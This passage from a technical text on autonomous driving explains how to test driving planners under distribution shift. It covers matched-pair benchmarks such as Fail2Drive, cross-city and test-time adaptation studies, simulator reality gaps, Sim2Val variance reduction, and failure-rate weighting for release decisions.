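The tester first chooses the change. It may be the place, the weather, the look of an object, the layout of the road or the behaviour that the situation calls for, such as waiting at an obstacle when every recorded driver went round one. The route, the other traffic and the car's starting speed should stay the same, so the tester runs matched pairs of drives and calculates

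relative drop = (familiar score − shifted score) / familiar score.

Suppose planner A completes 90% of the familiar routes and 72% of the shifted ones, while planner B completes 40% and 38%. Relative to its familiar score, A drops by 20% and B by only 5%, but A is still much better on the shifted routes. The shifted score alone isn't enough either, because we can't tell from it whether A did worse because of the change or because of those particular roads. A report should therefore include both scores as well as the drop.

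It also helps to count the pairs by outcome. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a planner completes both routes in 60, only the familiar route in 20, only the shifted route in 8 and neither in 12. Its success rate falls from 80% on the familiar routes to 68% on the shifted ones. The eight pairs in which it completed only the shifted route suggest that chance decides some of these drives, so the tester should repeat each drive several times.

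Some shifted routes may be impossible to finish. To check, the tester can run a hand-written program that reads the position of every object from the simulator. If that program can't finish a route either, the planner's failure on that route is only weak evidence of a flaw in the planner.

### Detecting a shift in new recordings

A team that has just recorded its first drives in a new area may not know which changes to test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe how a classifier can help:

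1. Take equal numbers of old and new recordings, and split each group in half.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves to tell old from new.
3. Test it on the second halves. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time.
4. Look at the recordings that it most confidently labels as new.
5. Work out the correct answers for those recordings and score the original model on them.

With 1,000 test images and no shift, the classifier would usually get between 469 and 531 right, so 600 would be clear evidence of a shift. But that range assumes the images are independent, and successive frames from one drive are nearly identical. A driving team should keep all frames from a drive in the same half of the data and base its statistics on the number of drives, not frames.

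Rabanser and colleagues experimented with small pictures of digits and everyday objects, not driving data. They detected shifts more reliably by comparing the outputs of a network already trained for the main task than by using the classifier. A driving team could likewise compare the speeds its planner chooses on old and new recordings. The classifier is more useful for finding examples of what has changed.

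A detected shift may be harmless. If the new cars have cameras with slightly warmer colours, the classifier could be right almost every time while the planner drives as well as before. The colours could also hide a more important difference, such as tram tracks, because the classifier can succeed using colour alone. The team can correct the colours and retrain the classifier to check for other differences.

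A shift is more dangerous when the inputs look almost the same but the right answer has changed. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), a paper on text analysis, warns that even an imperceptible change in the inputs can do great harm in this case. For example, a ban on right turns on red may not show up in the images, so a classifier that compares images from the two places would miss it, and someone has to compare the traffic rules by hand.

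The fifth step separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Comparing a planner's path with a human driver's has the same faults as displacement error, so it is better to rebuild the most unusual scenes in a simulator and let the model drive through them.

### Fail2Drive

The most thorough public shift test for driving models is Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built in the CARLA simulator. Most CARLA benchmarks test models on the same kinds of scenario that they trained on, with the same few objects. Fail2Drive has 100 matched pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres each, and 17 new classes of scenario. The classes fall into four groups:

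- **Things to ignore**, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a crowd standing on the pavement.
- **Things to steer around**, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or a car parked at an odd angle.
- **Things to slow down for**, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, or a car ahead that brakes with its brake lights off.
- **Situations that need new behaviour**, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people who are walking in the lane.

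The researchers tested seven learned models and a rule-based program, and ran each three times.

| Model | Main input | Success on familiar routes | Success on shifted routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| ORION | Cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
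| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D | True simulator data, hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The average relative drop for the learned models was 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. Their driving scores fell by only about 9% on average, because a car can hit something and still keep more than half of its score for the route. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned model on the familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the shifted ones, so a team that compared them only on familiar routes could pick the wrong one.

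For finer comparisons, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) into

combined score = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR),

which is zero if either part is zero. Among the four strongest learned models, the combined score fell by an average of 53.6% when the situation required new behaviour and 33.6% when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar. It fell by only 7.2% when the car had to slow down and about 4% when it had to ignore something.

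#### The printed road and the blocked road

In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, and in four of the scenario's five versions the wall has a full-size picture of a road on it. The combined score of all four models fell from around 100 to zero. In one example, SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, planned a path along the pictured road and recognised a car in the picture.

The illusion can't fully explain these failures. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive images. The models scored zero, so they also failed at the fifth wall, which showed plain brick.

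Other routes had trucks, vans or hay bales blocking every lane. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, the most of the four. The simulator gave it the true position of each object, so better cameras or object detection would not have helped. TransFuser++ lost 26.7%, and in one example it detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed. Alpamayo 1.5 similarly planned paths into obstacles that its representation of the images revealed.

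Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models react to familiar CARLA patterns rather than to whether the road ahead is free. The roadworks scenarios support this. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. This confirmed in closed loop the reliance on cones that they had already found in its plans. Removing the main warning sign cut TransFuser++'s score from 33.15 to zero. SimLingo hit people walking in its lane in 87% of cases, while its text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

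#### What the drop includes

In the tests with walls, blocked roads and people walking in the lane, the familiar route used for comparison has no obstacle. The drop in performance therefore includes both the difficulty of stopping for any obstacle and the effect of an unfamiliar object or situation. Adding a test with a familiar obstacle on the familiar route would separate the two effects.

PDMLite-F2D's small drop shows that the routes can be completed. It isn't evidence that hand-written rules handle unexpected situations better, because the researchers had extended the rules to cover the new scenarios.

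Results for individual classes also need care, because the 100 pairs are spread across 17 classes, or about six per class on average. Relative changes are unreliable when the starting score is low. UniAD appeared to improve by 84% at steering around unfamiliar obstacles, but its score rose only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. When stickers or snow covered parts of stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, mainly because it stopped too far from the line. CARLA penalises that, although it is much less dangerous than driving through without stopping.

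### Driving in a city the model has never seen

Buildings, road layouts, traffic rules and driving habits all change together in a new city, so a cross-city test measures their combined effect but can't separate them. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used nuScenes for such a test. They trained models on the Singapore recordings and tested them in Boston, alongside models trained on both cities.

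The models trained only in Singapore were much worse at perception. Object detection scored 10.18 instead of 16.45, and overhead segmentation of the scene scored 43.47 instead of 76.01. UniAD's plans worsened less, with a displacement error of 1.045 metres instead of 0.871 and a collision rate of 0.442% instead of 0.373%.

These planning scores may miss much of the drop in performance, since displacement error changes little when a planner stops using its cameras. But the comparison favours the models trained on both cities, because they had more than twice as many training samples, including some from Boston's streets.

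Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested the opposite direction, training the planner SparseDrive only on Boston recordings and scoring it in three areas of Singapore. They also tried adapting the model during the test, and the table gives the results.

| Test area | Displacement error | After adaptation | Share of the increase recovered | Collision rate | After adaptation |
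|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 9.9% | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 35.6% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21.3% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Displacement error is a poor measure of safety. Before adaptation, it was almost equal in One-North and Queenstown, but the collision rate was more than four times as high in One-North.

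The table also lacks a SparseDrive model trained in Singapore. If Singapore's routes have more turns, even a model trained there might have an error well above 0.61 metres, and part of the increase would come from the routes rather than from unfamiliarity.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained on local and out-of-city data, using simulated driving on nuPlan maps. A policy cloned from 3,200 Boston scenarios reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios, compared with 55% for a policy cloned from the same number of Singapore scenarios. Using local recordings therefore raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points, but the local policy still failed 45% of the time. A team that blamed all of the Boston policy's failures on the new city would overestimate how much local data would help.

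### Adapting the model while it drives

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, without labelled examples. The method in the SparseDrive table changes only the scale and offset values in some of the network's normalisation layers. Across six planners, these made up an average of about 0.01% of the weights, and adjusting them took about 20 milliseconds per frame. At each frame, the method takes four steps:

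1. It measures how unsure the model is about the objects it detects. For an object with probability q, the uncertainty is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.5.
2. It recomputes the previous frame's plan and measures the squared distance between where that plan would have put the car by now and where the car is.
3. It adjusts the selected weights to reduce the sum of the two measures.
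4. It keeps the weights close to a running average of their recent values, and undoes the adjustment unless it made the second measure smaller.

The second measure helps more on a recording than it would on the road. A human drove the car in the recording, so the model gets regular feedback on how a person drove that street. When the planner is in control, the car goes roughly where the planner sends it, so its motion would closely match even a bad plan, such as one to drive into a wall. The recoveries in Singapore may therefore be larger than a deployed car would achieve.

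Fang and colleagues tested adaptation in closed loop, but only with heavy image noise on ten Bench2Drive routes. It raised the driving scores of all five models. TransFuser++ improved from 50.01 to 59.34 (73.42 on clean images), and SparseDriveV2 from 40.56 to 45.28 (82.57 on clean images). When they had results for several settings, they reported the best one, and CARLA scores can differ by about five points between runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

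The method seems best suited to conditions that make the view worse without changing how the car should drive. With artificial fog on nuScenes, it removed an average of 57.6% of the increase in displacement error across six planners, and with snow it removed 26.0%. It also needs accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. When the researchers blurred UniAD's images and added typical errors of 1 metre and 2 degrees to these estimates, the method removed 57.5% of the increase. With errors of 2 metres and 5 degrees, it removed only 3.9%.

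Neither measure can teach a car a new traffic rule or how to wait at a blocked road if it has never learned to. The team has to retrain the model on these before it drives in places that require them.

### Collecting more varied recordings

Training on more recordings of the same streets does little to improve a model's performance on new streets, as Lilja and colleagues found with their mapping models. The evidence that recording in more places helps is weaker than a recent headline result suggests.

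Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, compared two training sets of 63,000 scenarios. One came only from nuPlan, and the other mixed nuPlan with Argoverse 2. The model was a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Its surprise score for a scenario is

s = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖² / d,

where d is the number of values in the representation. On Argoverse 2 scenarios from Miami and Austin, the mixed training set gave an average surprise of 0.228, compared with 0.273 for nuPlan alone, which is 16.5% lower.

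This score measures surprise, not driving performance, and the model did no planning. Surprise is also measured in each model's own internal representation, so a model whose representations vary less could score lower without predicting traffic any better.

The comparison also changes more than the variety of the training data. Argoverse 2 supplied about three quarters of the pool from which Jaiswal drew the mixed set, and the test scenarios came from the same collection and the same two cities, so the benefit may simply come from training on local data. Jaiswal answers that a model trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios had more local data but a higher surprise, 0.264. But that model became unstable during training and was trained only once.

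A better experiment would train planners on equal amounts of data from one, two and four cities, then have them drive in a city absent from all their training data. Until someone runs it, the best reason to record in varied places is that a cue and a cause that always occur together in one city may not occur together in another.

### Practising on the new city's map

NOMAD, a method from Wang and colleagues, prepares a policy for a new city without any recordings of people driving there. It needs a lane-level map, the speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density.

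A program places cars on the map and gives each one a destination. Copies of the same policy then drive all the cars, starting from the policy cloned in the first city, and learn by trial and error. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Points alone could produce strange driving, so training maximises

reward objective − 0.08 × average D(π₀ ‖ π),

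where π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the original's. The penalty keeps habits learned from human drivers unless the new map gives a reason to change them. Training took a billion steps, or 72 hours of computing on one NVIDIA A100 processor.

The Boston policy's success rate in Singapore rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version the researchers used. Most of the gain came from staying on the road, as failures that involved leaving it fell from 36.0% of scenarios to 0.9%. Policies from Singapore had kept driving on the left in Boston. In one example, this caused a head-on collision after 3.6 seconds, while the cars trained with NOMAD kept right and all reached their destinations.

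Extra practice alone doesn't explain the result, because when Wang and colleagues gave another Boston policy the same kind of training on Boston's map, it improved much less in Singapore. Adding 3,200 human drives from Singapore to the local practice brought only a modest further gain.

The policies received the positions of roads and vehicles directly, so these results don't show whether a camera-based planner would recognise Singapore's signs or road markings. In the main test, copies of the policy also drove the other cars, so a policy could do well and still misjudge local drivers, whose habits aren't on the map. NOMAD also had trouble with features that the map left out, such as kerbside parking.

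### Generating street images and dangerous scenes

If a new city differs mainly in appearance, generated images may help. Qian and colleagues took labelled Singapore scenes and used an image generator to redraw them in the style of Boston, keeping the lanes and objects where they were. The style came from a vision-language model's descriptions of unlabelled Boston video. The researchers trained first on the generated scenes, then on the real Singapore recordings.

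In Boston, detection improved from 10.18 to 13.06 and the segmentation score from 43.47 to 50.84. UniAD's displacement error fell from 1.045 to 0.984 metres and its collision rate from 0.442% to 0.350%. A simpler form of image enhancement achieved almost the same collision rate, 0.353%, so a team should try that first. The collision rate was lower than that of the model trained on both cities, even though perception was still far worse. This mismatch is another reason not to rely on these planning scores.

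Generated images can also make a planner worse. When Qian and colleagues based the style description on Singapore video instead of Boston video, UniAD's displacement error rose to 1.169 metres, higher than with no generated images. The method also keeps the original lanes and traffic, so its Boston-style streets presumably still have cars driving on the left, and a planner could learn to associate Boston's buildings with the wrong side of the road. Practice on the local map would address that risk, and generated images would supply the local appearance that NOMAD leaves out, but neither study tested the combination.

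Generated scenes can also supply emergencies that are too dangerous to record. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) rebuilt 53 nuScenes scenes in three dimensions and put one of the other vehicles on a collision course with the car or placed it in the way. For each scene, a path-finding program computed how the car could swerve or brake in time. After quality checks, 188 generated scenes remained, each of which took about 20 minutes to process.

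The researchers trained two planners further on 100 of these scenes and 100 ordinary ones, then tested them in NeuroNCAP, which renders its images with different software. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD's barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD hit fewer stationary obstacles but had slightly more frontal and side collisions. On separate generated scenes, however, UniAD's displacement error three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres. It had learned to match the path-finding program's paths, but not to avoid most collisions when driving.

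SparseDrive had received nine extra path templates based on the generated scenes. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that these made evasive driving easier to learn, though adding them without training raised the collision rate to 57.0%. The improvement came with worse results on ordinary nuScenes scenes, where SparseDrive's displacement error three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres and its collision rate from 0.23% to 0.34%. Its closed-loop driving got worse again after the second of five passes through the data, so the researchers used the version from the second pass. If they chose it by its NeuroNCAP results, the 28.2% is somewhat optimistic.

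### Work-zone recordings and the simulator's own shortcuts

Work zones combine several of these changes, with temporary lanes, unfamiliar objects and rules that override the usual ones. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 kilometres of driving by day and night along a German motorway work zone. They also built a simulated version in CARLA with 24 scenarios and the signs and markings of six countries or regions. A lidar-based detector trained on general driving data scored 55.81 on the real daytime work-zone recordings, compared with 79.40 when trained on work-zone recordings.

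They then trained small versions of UniAD and VAD on real recordings, simulated ones or both. The table gives average displacement error and collision rate on held-out real recordings.

| Planner | Real only | Simulated only | Real and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, day | 0.74 m, 2.14% | 7.57 m, 6.98% | 0.66 m, 1.17% |
| UniAD, night | 0.90 m, 2.19% | 8.13 m, 5.51% | 0.84 m, 1.65% |
| VAD, day | 0.62 m, 1.87% | 8.32 m, 6.78% | 0.53 m, 1.09% |
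| VAD, night | 0.94 m, 2.16% | 9.33 m, 5.82% | 0.83 m, 1.78% |

Simulated data was useless alone but cut the collision rate by 18% to 45% when added to real recordings. But the held-out recordings came from the same stretch of road as the training data, so the planners may have recognised parts of it, as the mapping models did on nuScenes. Xie and colleagues name the single site as their main limitation. Their results support mixing the two kinds of data, but a team would need to test its planner in a second work zone to find out whether it can handle an unfamiliar one.

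Simulated data can also teach a planner to rely on patterns that come from the scenario design and don't hold reliably on real streets. In CARLA's standard scenarios, pedestrians appear only when they matter to the drive, and only emergency vehicles take another car's right of way. In Fail2Drive, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car, instead of an emergency vehicle, failed to give way.

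The emergencies that Theocharous and colleagues generated could create a similar cue. The vehicle they moved was always a threat, and moving it may leave faint traces in the images. A planner could learn to swerve when it detects those traces. To prevent this, a team can move just as many vehicles onto harmless paths, so that the traces no longer predict danger. It can then train the old-or-new classifier on real and generated images to find what still distinguishes them. It can also check on real recordings that the planner doesn't swerve for ordinary traffic.

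## Checking a simulator against the road

A team that trains or tests a planner in simulation needs to know how far to trust the results. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead testers. A planner that passes in simulation but fails on the road gives them false confidence. A failure that occurs only in simulation is a false alarm, and engineers may spend weeks trying to fix it.

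Comparing overall failure rates can hide both failures that occur only in the simulator and failures that occur only on the road. Suppose a team runs the same 100 tests in a simulator and on a track. Two tests fail in both places, five fail only in the simulator and five fail only on the track. The failure rate is 7% in each, yet the simulator missed five of the seven real failures. To see this, the team has to pair each test's two results and count all four possible outcomes.

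### The parts of the reality gap

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to measure each part of the gap separately.

| Part | What can differ | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | Lighting, textures or laser returns | Compare real and simulated images of the same scene, then compare what a detector finds in each |
| Vehicle response | How the car turns, accelerates or stops after a command | Send the same commands to both cars and compare their paths, turning circles and stopping distances |
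| Other road users | How fast they drive, how close they get and whether they react | Compare speeds and gaps with recorded traffic, then check reactions to a car that does something new |
| Timing | The delay between the camera image and the brakes | Record timestamps on the real car and add the same delays to the simulator |

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies, of which 56 dealt with camera images and 50 with the realism of traffic. Only two modelled the timing of the car's computer. Small delays can matter, because a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If a simulator leaves out a delay that long and the simulated car stops a metre short of an obstacle, the real car would hit the obstacle.

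Most differences matter less than this, and some don't affect the driving at all. More realistic images, for example, may leave every plan unchanged. The survey sorts measurements into four levels: what the sensors record, how the planner drives, how the vehicle moves and whether the drive is safe. Only 61 studies measured more than one level, and three measured all four. A tester can find out which differences matter by changing the simulator, for instance by adding a delay and counting how many previously passed tests now fail.

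### A model car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated several parts of the gap by running matching tests in simulation and reality. Their vehicle was a Donkey Car, a small model car, and its two indoor tracks were no more than 6 metres long. They used four kinds of test:

- **Software only:** the car and its surroundings were both simulated.
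- **Vehicle in the loop:** the real car moved, but its driving system received simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car used its own sensors, with virtual objects added to their data.
- **Real:** nothing was simulated.

The tests covered a network that had learned to steer from camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. Both passed every test with obstacles on straight sections. The table shows the failures in harder conditions.

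| Driving system and conditions | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

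The same simulator therefore underestimated how well the camera network would drive on the bend and overestimated how well it would drive in the unfamiliar room. A team couldn't correct for this by assuming that the simulator's estimates were generally too low or generally too high.

The modular system's failures came from its sensing. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality. This result is a reason to be cautious about tests that assume perfect perception. According to the survey, Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, permits this assumption in its virtual-testing protocol.

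The simulated car also responded differently to steering. With the same steering commands, the real car's left turns had an average radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. For right turns the difference was only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that the simulated car's settings were based on right turns, so a tester should check both directions.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts, but the samples are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%. Its images also resembled real ones partly because most of each picture was real. Because it needs a physical car, a team can't use it for millions of drives.

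The experiment covers only part of the gap between simulator and road. The tracks had no moving traffic, so the researchers didn't test the effects of road users' reactions. They also ran all the driving software on one workstation to keep the delays equal, so they didn't test the effects of a slower onboard computer. They expect similar problems in full-size cars, though to a different degree, and acknowledge that their simulator's simple graphics may have exaggerated the gap.

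Comparable experiments with full-size cars are hard. *DriveE2E* explains that the traffic at a real junction never repeats exactly, and controlling it artificially could endanger other people. A model from the CARLA simulator also needs adapting to a real car's sensors and controls before it can drive one.

### Game engines, reconstructed scenes and generated worlds

CARLA uses a game engine to draw a world from three-dimensional models. The tester controls every object, so CARLA suits matched pairs. However, the images look artificial and the scenes follow scripts. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves CARLA out of its evaluation because a model can overfit to those images and to the small number of scenes.

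AlpaSim instead rebuilds scenes from recordings of real streets. NVIDIA initially supplied about 900 scenes, each 20 seconds long. As the car moves, the simulator renders what the car's cameras would see from its new position. Separate programs handle the images, traffic, vehicle control and physics, and a tester can add delays. The tester can therefore change one part of the reality gap at a time.

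The simulated view becomes less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded route, because the original cameras did not record everything it should now show. Traffic is another weakness if it only repeats the recording, as it does in the AlpaSim challenge track that *Lao Siji* (2026) uses. This matters because even the human drivers' own paths scored much lower on nuPlan when the traffic reacted.

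In a generated world, a neural network produces the sensor data as the car drives. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera images and lidar data. An engineer can change the weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles or send the car down a different route. Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where reconstructed scenes don't, and its example scenes include a tornado and an elephant. Its announcement doesn't include measurements comparing simulated drives with real ones.

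Wayve claims more directly that early simulated tests with its GAIA-3 model closely mirror results on the road and that five times fewer synthetic tests have to be rejected, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). The article gives no correlation, failure rates or number of tests. *GAIA-2* (2025), a technical report on the previous model, describes how to control the generated video, including with data from a driving model's internal representation. Controlling a scene doesn't show that a planner would behave the same way in its real counterpart. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation.

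*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) evaluates its generated images using FID, a measure of how far their statistics are from those of real images. For six-camera video, FID was 19.62 over 21 frames and 58.90 over 211, so realism may decline as a simulated drive gets longer. These figures don't show whether any decline affects the driving.

Generated worlds are useful for testing rare events, but simulations of these events are also the hardest to check because a team is unlikely to have a real recording of, for example, an elephant in the road. The team can at least set aside recordings of less unusual events, such as a vehicle driving on the wrong side, and compare its planner's behavior in a generated version with the real drive. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model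 intended for safety-critical use.

### Ranking models and estimating how often they fail

Xiaomi also tested six versions of its driving model in its simulator's generated world and in real vehicles. It reports that the versions ranked in the same order in both settings on two faults, dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and braking too late (−0.84). The correlations are probably negative because one test counted failures and the other gave a score that rises with better driving.

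This is better evidence than a general statement that the simulator is realistic, but it comes from only six versions. With so few, the true correlation for late braking could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Xiaomi also presents the two faults as examples, so agreement on other faults may be weaker.

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real results wouldn't show that the simulated failure rates are accurate. Suppose models A, B and C fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of real tests, and in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, and the simulator ranks the models correctly, but it understates each failure rate by a factor of ten. Xiaomi's report doesn't give the absolute failure rates that would reveal such an error.

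*SimFoundry* (2026), a study of robot simulation, uses a second measure, called mean maximum rank violation, that suits teams that only need a ranking. For each model, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that model and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all the models. If the simulator swaps A and B, the differences for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0 percentage points, and the average is 0.67. If it swaps B and C, they are 0, 2 and 2, and the average is 1.33. The measure is rightly small when the simulator swaps two nearly equal models.

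### Using simulation to make real tests count for more

A team may be able to use an inaccurate simulator to estimate real performance, provided it also has some real tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, adapt a statistical method called control variates for this purpose. It requires three sets of results:

- F, the results of n real drives
- G, the simulated results for the same n scenes
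- G′, the simulated results for k additional scenes

If F̄, Ḡ and Ḡ′ are the averages of these sets, the estimate of average real performance is

estimate = F̄ − β(Ḡ − Ḡ′),

where β sets the size of the correction. Suppose the result of interest is the distance to the nearest vehicle. The average is 9 metres in the real drives, 10 metres in the matching simulations and 11 metres in the additional ones. The scenes in the real tests were apparently more crowded than usual, so their average is probably too low. With β at 0.8, the corrected estimate is 9 − 0.8 × (10 − 11) = 9.8 metres.

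The simulator's distances don't need to be accurate. If the simulator added 2 metres to every gap, Ḡ and Ḡ′ would both rise by 2 and the correction would stay the same. More generally, if the paired and additional scenes come from the same population, Ḡ and Ḡ′ have the same expected value, so the expected correction is zero for any fixed β and the estimate is right on average.

What the correction changes is the variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the team repeated the whole exercise. For independent scenes, it is

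variance = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] / n + β² Var(G) / k.

The covariance, Cov(F, G), is large when real and simulated results rise and fall together. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value,

β = [k / (k + n)] × Cov(F, G) / Var(G).

Substituting this into the previous formula gives

variance = [Var(F) / n] × [1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. The first factor is the variance from the real drives alone, so the second shows how much the simulator helps.

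Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the team has far more simulated scenes than real drives, so that k / (k + n) is close to 1. The variance falls to about 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of what it would be without the simulator. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of drives, 100 real drives give as precise an estimate as about 278 would without the simulator. With 100 real drives and only 400 additional simulations, k / (k + n) is 0.8, the variance falls to 0.49 of what it would be without the simulator, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 200 real drives alone.

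#### What the method achieved on real roads

Luo and colleagues tried the method on an end-to-end driving model. They had 138 real drives at junctions and 75 on curves, all with matching simulations. They also had 781 additional simulations at junctions and 423 on curves. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording, then let the model drive for eight. NVIDIA has since said that the simulations came from AlpaSim.

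At junctions, the correlation for the distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995, and the variance fell by 82.9%. The team would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision without simulation. On curves, the variance fell by 69.5%. The correction lowered the average distance at junctions from 10.56 to 9.59 metres and raised it on curves from 10.77 to 11.94 metres. For the car's distance from the centre of its lane, the variance fell by 81.7% at junctions. The paper gives a reduction of 74.3% on curves, but the variances printed beside it imply about 92%.

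The very high correlation may be weaker evidence for the simulator than it seems. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on how busy the street was, so a simulator that puts the recorded traffic in the right places will reproduce much of the variation, even if the planner drives somewhat differently. The correlation also covers drives by only one model, so it doesn't show whether the simulator would rank several models correctly. The reductions were calculated from the formulas, and checking that the corrected averages were closer to the truth would take a much larger set of real drives.

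When real and simulated results are barely correlated, the simulator does little to reduce the variance of the estimate. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the real results, but the variance fell by only about 6%, because those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate.

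The method also works poorly for rare crashes. Suppose F is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and none of the 100 real drives ends in a crash. The measured covariance is then zero, so β is zero and the simulations don't affect the estimate, however many crashes they contain. The formulas then estimate a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty, which is wrong. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and doesn't cover the extreme cases that matter most for safety.

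#### When the real drives don't represent the roads ahead

The derivation assumes that the real and simulated scenes are all a random sample of the driving the team wants to know about. Suppose a planner fails in 2% of daytime drives and 10% of night drives, and the planned service will run half its trips at night. Its true failure rate will be 6%. If the team tests only by day, its estimate will settle near 2%, and a million more daytime simulations will make the team more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 6%.

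Adding simulated night drives doesn't solve the problem, because the paired scenes and the additional scenes then come from different populations and the correction no longer averages out to zero. It shifts the estimate by an amount that depends on how the simulator represents night driving, which none of the real drives has tested. If the simulator makes headlights too bright or pedestrians too easy to see, the error can't be found from the formula.

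Test teams often have the opposite bias. Luo and colleagues note that real data collection tends to favour interesting or safety-critical scenes, and suggest that future versions of the method could adjust for how the team chose them. If the team has real drives from both day and night, it can already make a separate estimate for each, using separate pairs, and weight the two by how much of the planned service will run in each. If it has no night drives, it needs to collect some first.

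The pairs also go out of date. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that retraining the planner, replacing a sensor or updating the simulator can change which parts of the reality gap matter. A correlation measured with the old planner may not hold for the new one, so the team needs some new real drives with each major version.

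## Deciding whether and where to release

Weighting separate estimates, as with the day and night drives, works for any number of conditions. If a planned service will spend a share wᵢ of its distance in condition i, and the planner fails at a rate λᵢ there, the overall failure rate is

R = Σᵢ wᵢλᵢ.

Suppose a planner fails once per million kilometres on clear roads, 3 times in rain and 50 times in work zones, and the company can open its service in either of two districts.

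| Condition | Failures per million km | Share of driving in district A | Adds to A's rate | Share of driving in district B | Adds to B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roads | 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 85% | 0.85 |
| Rain | 3 | 9% | 0.27 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Work zones | 50 | 1% | 0.50 | 5% | 2.50 |
| All driving | | 100% | 1.67 | 100% | 3.65 |

The same model would fail more than twice as often in district B as in district A, and work zones would account for 68% of its failures in B. If the company had set a limit of 2 failures per million kilometres, it could release the model in A but not in B.

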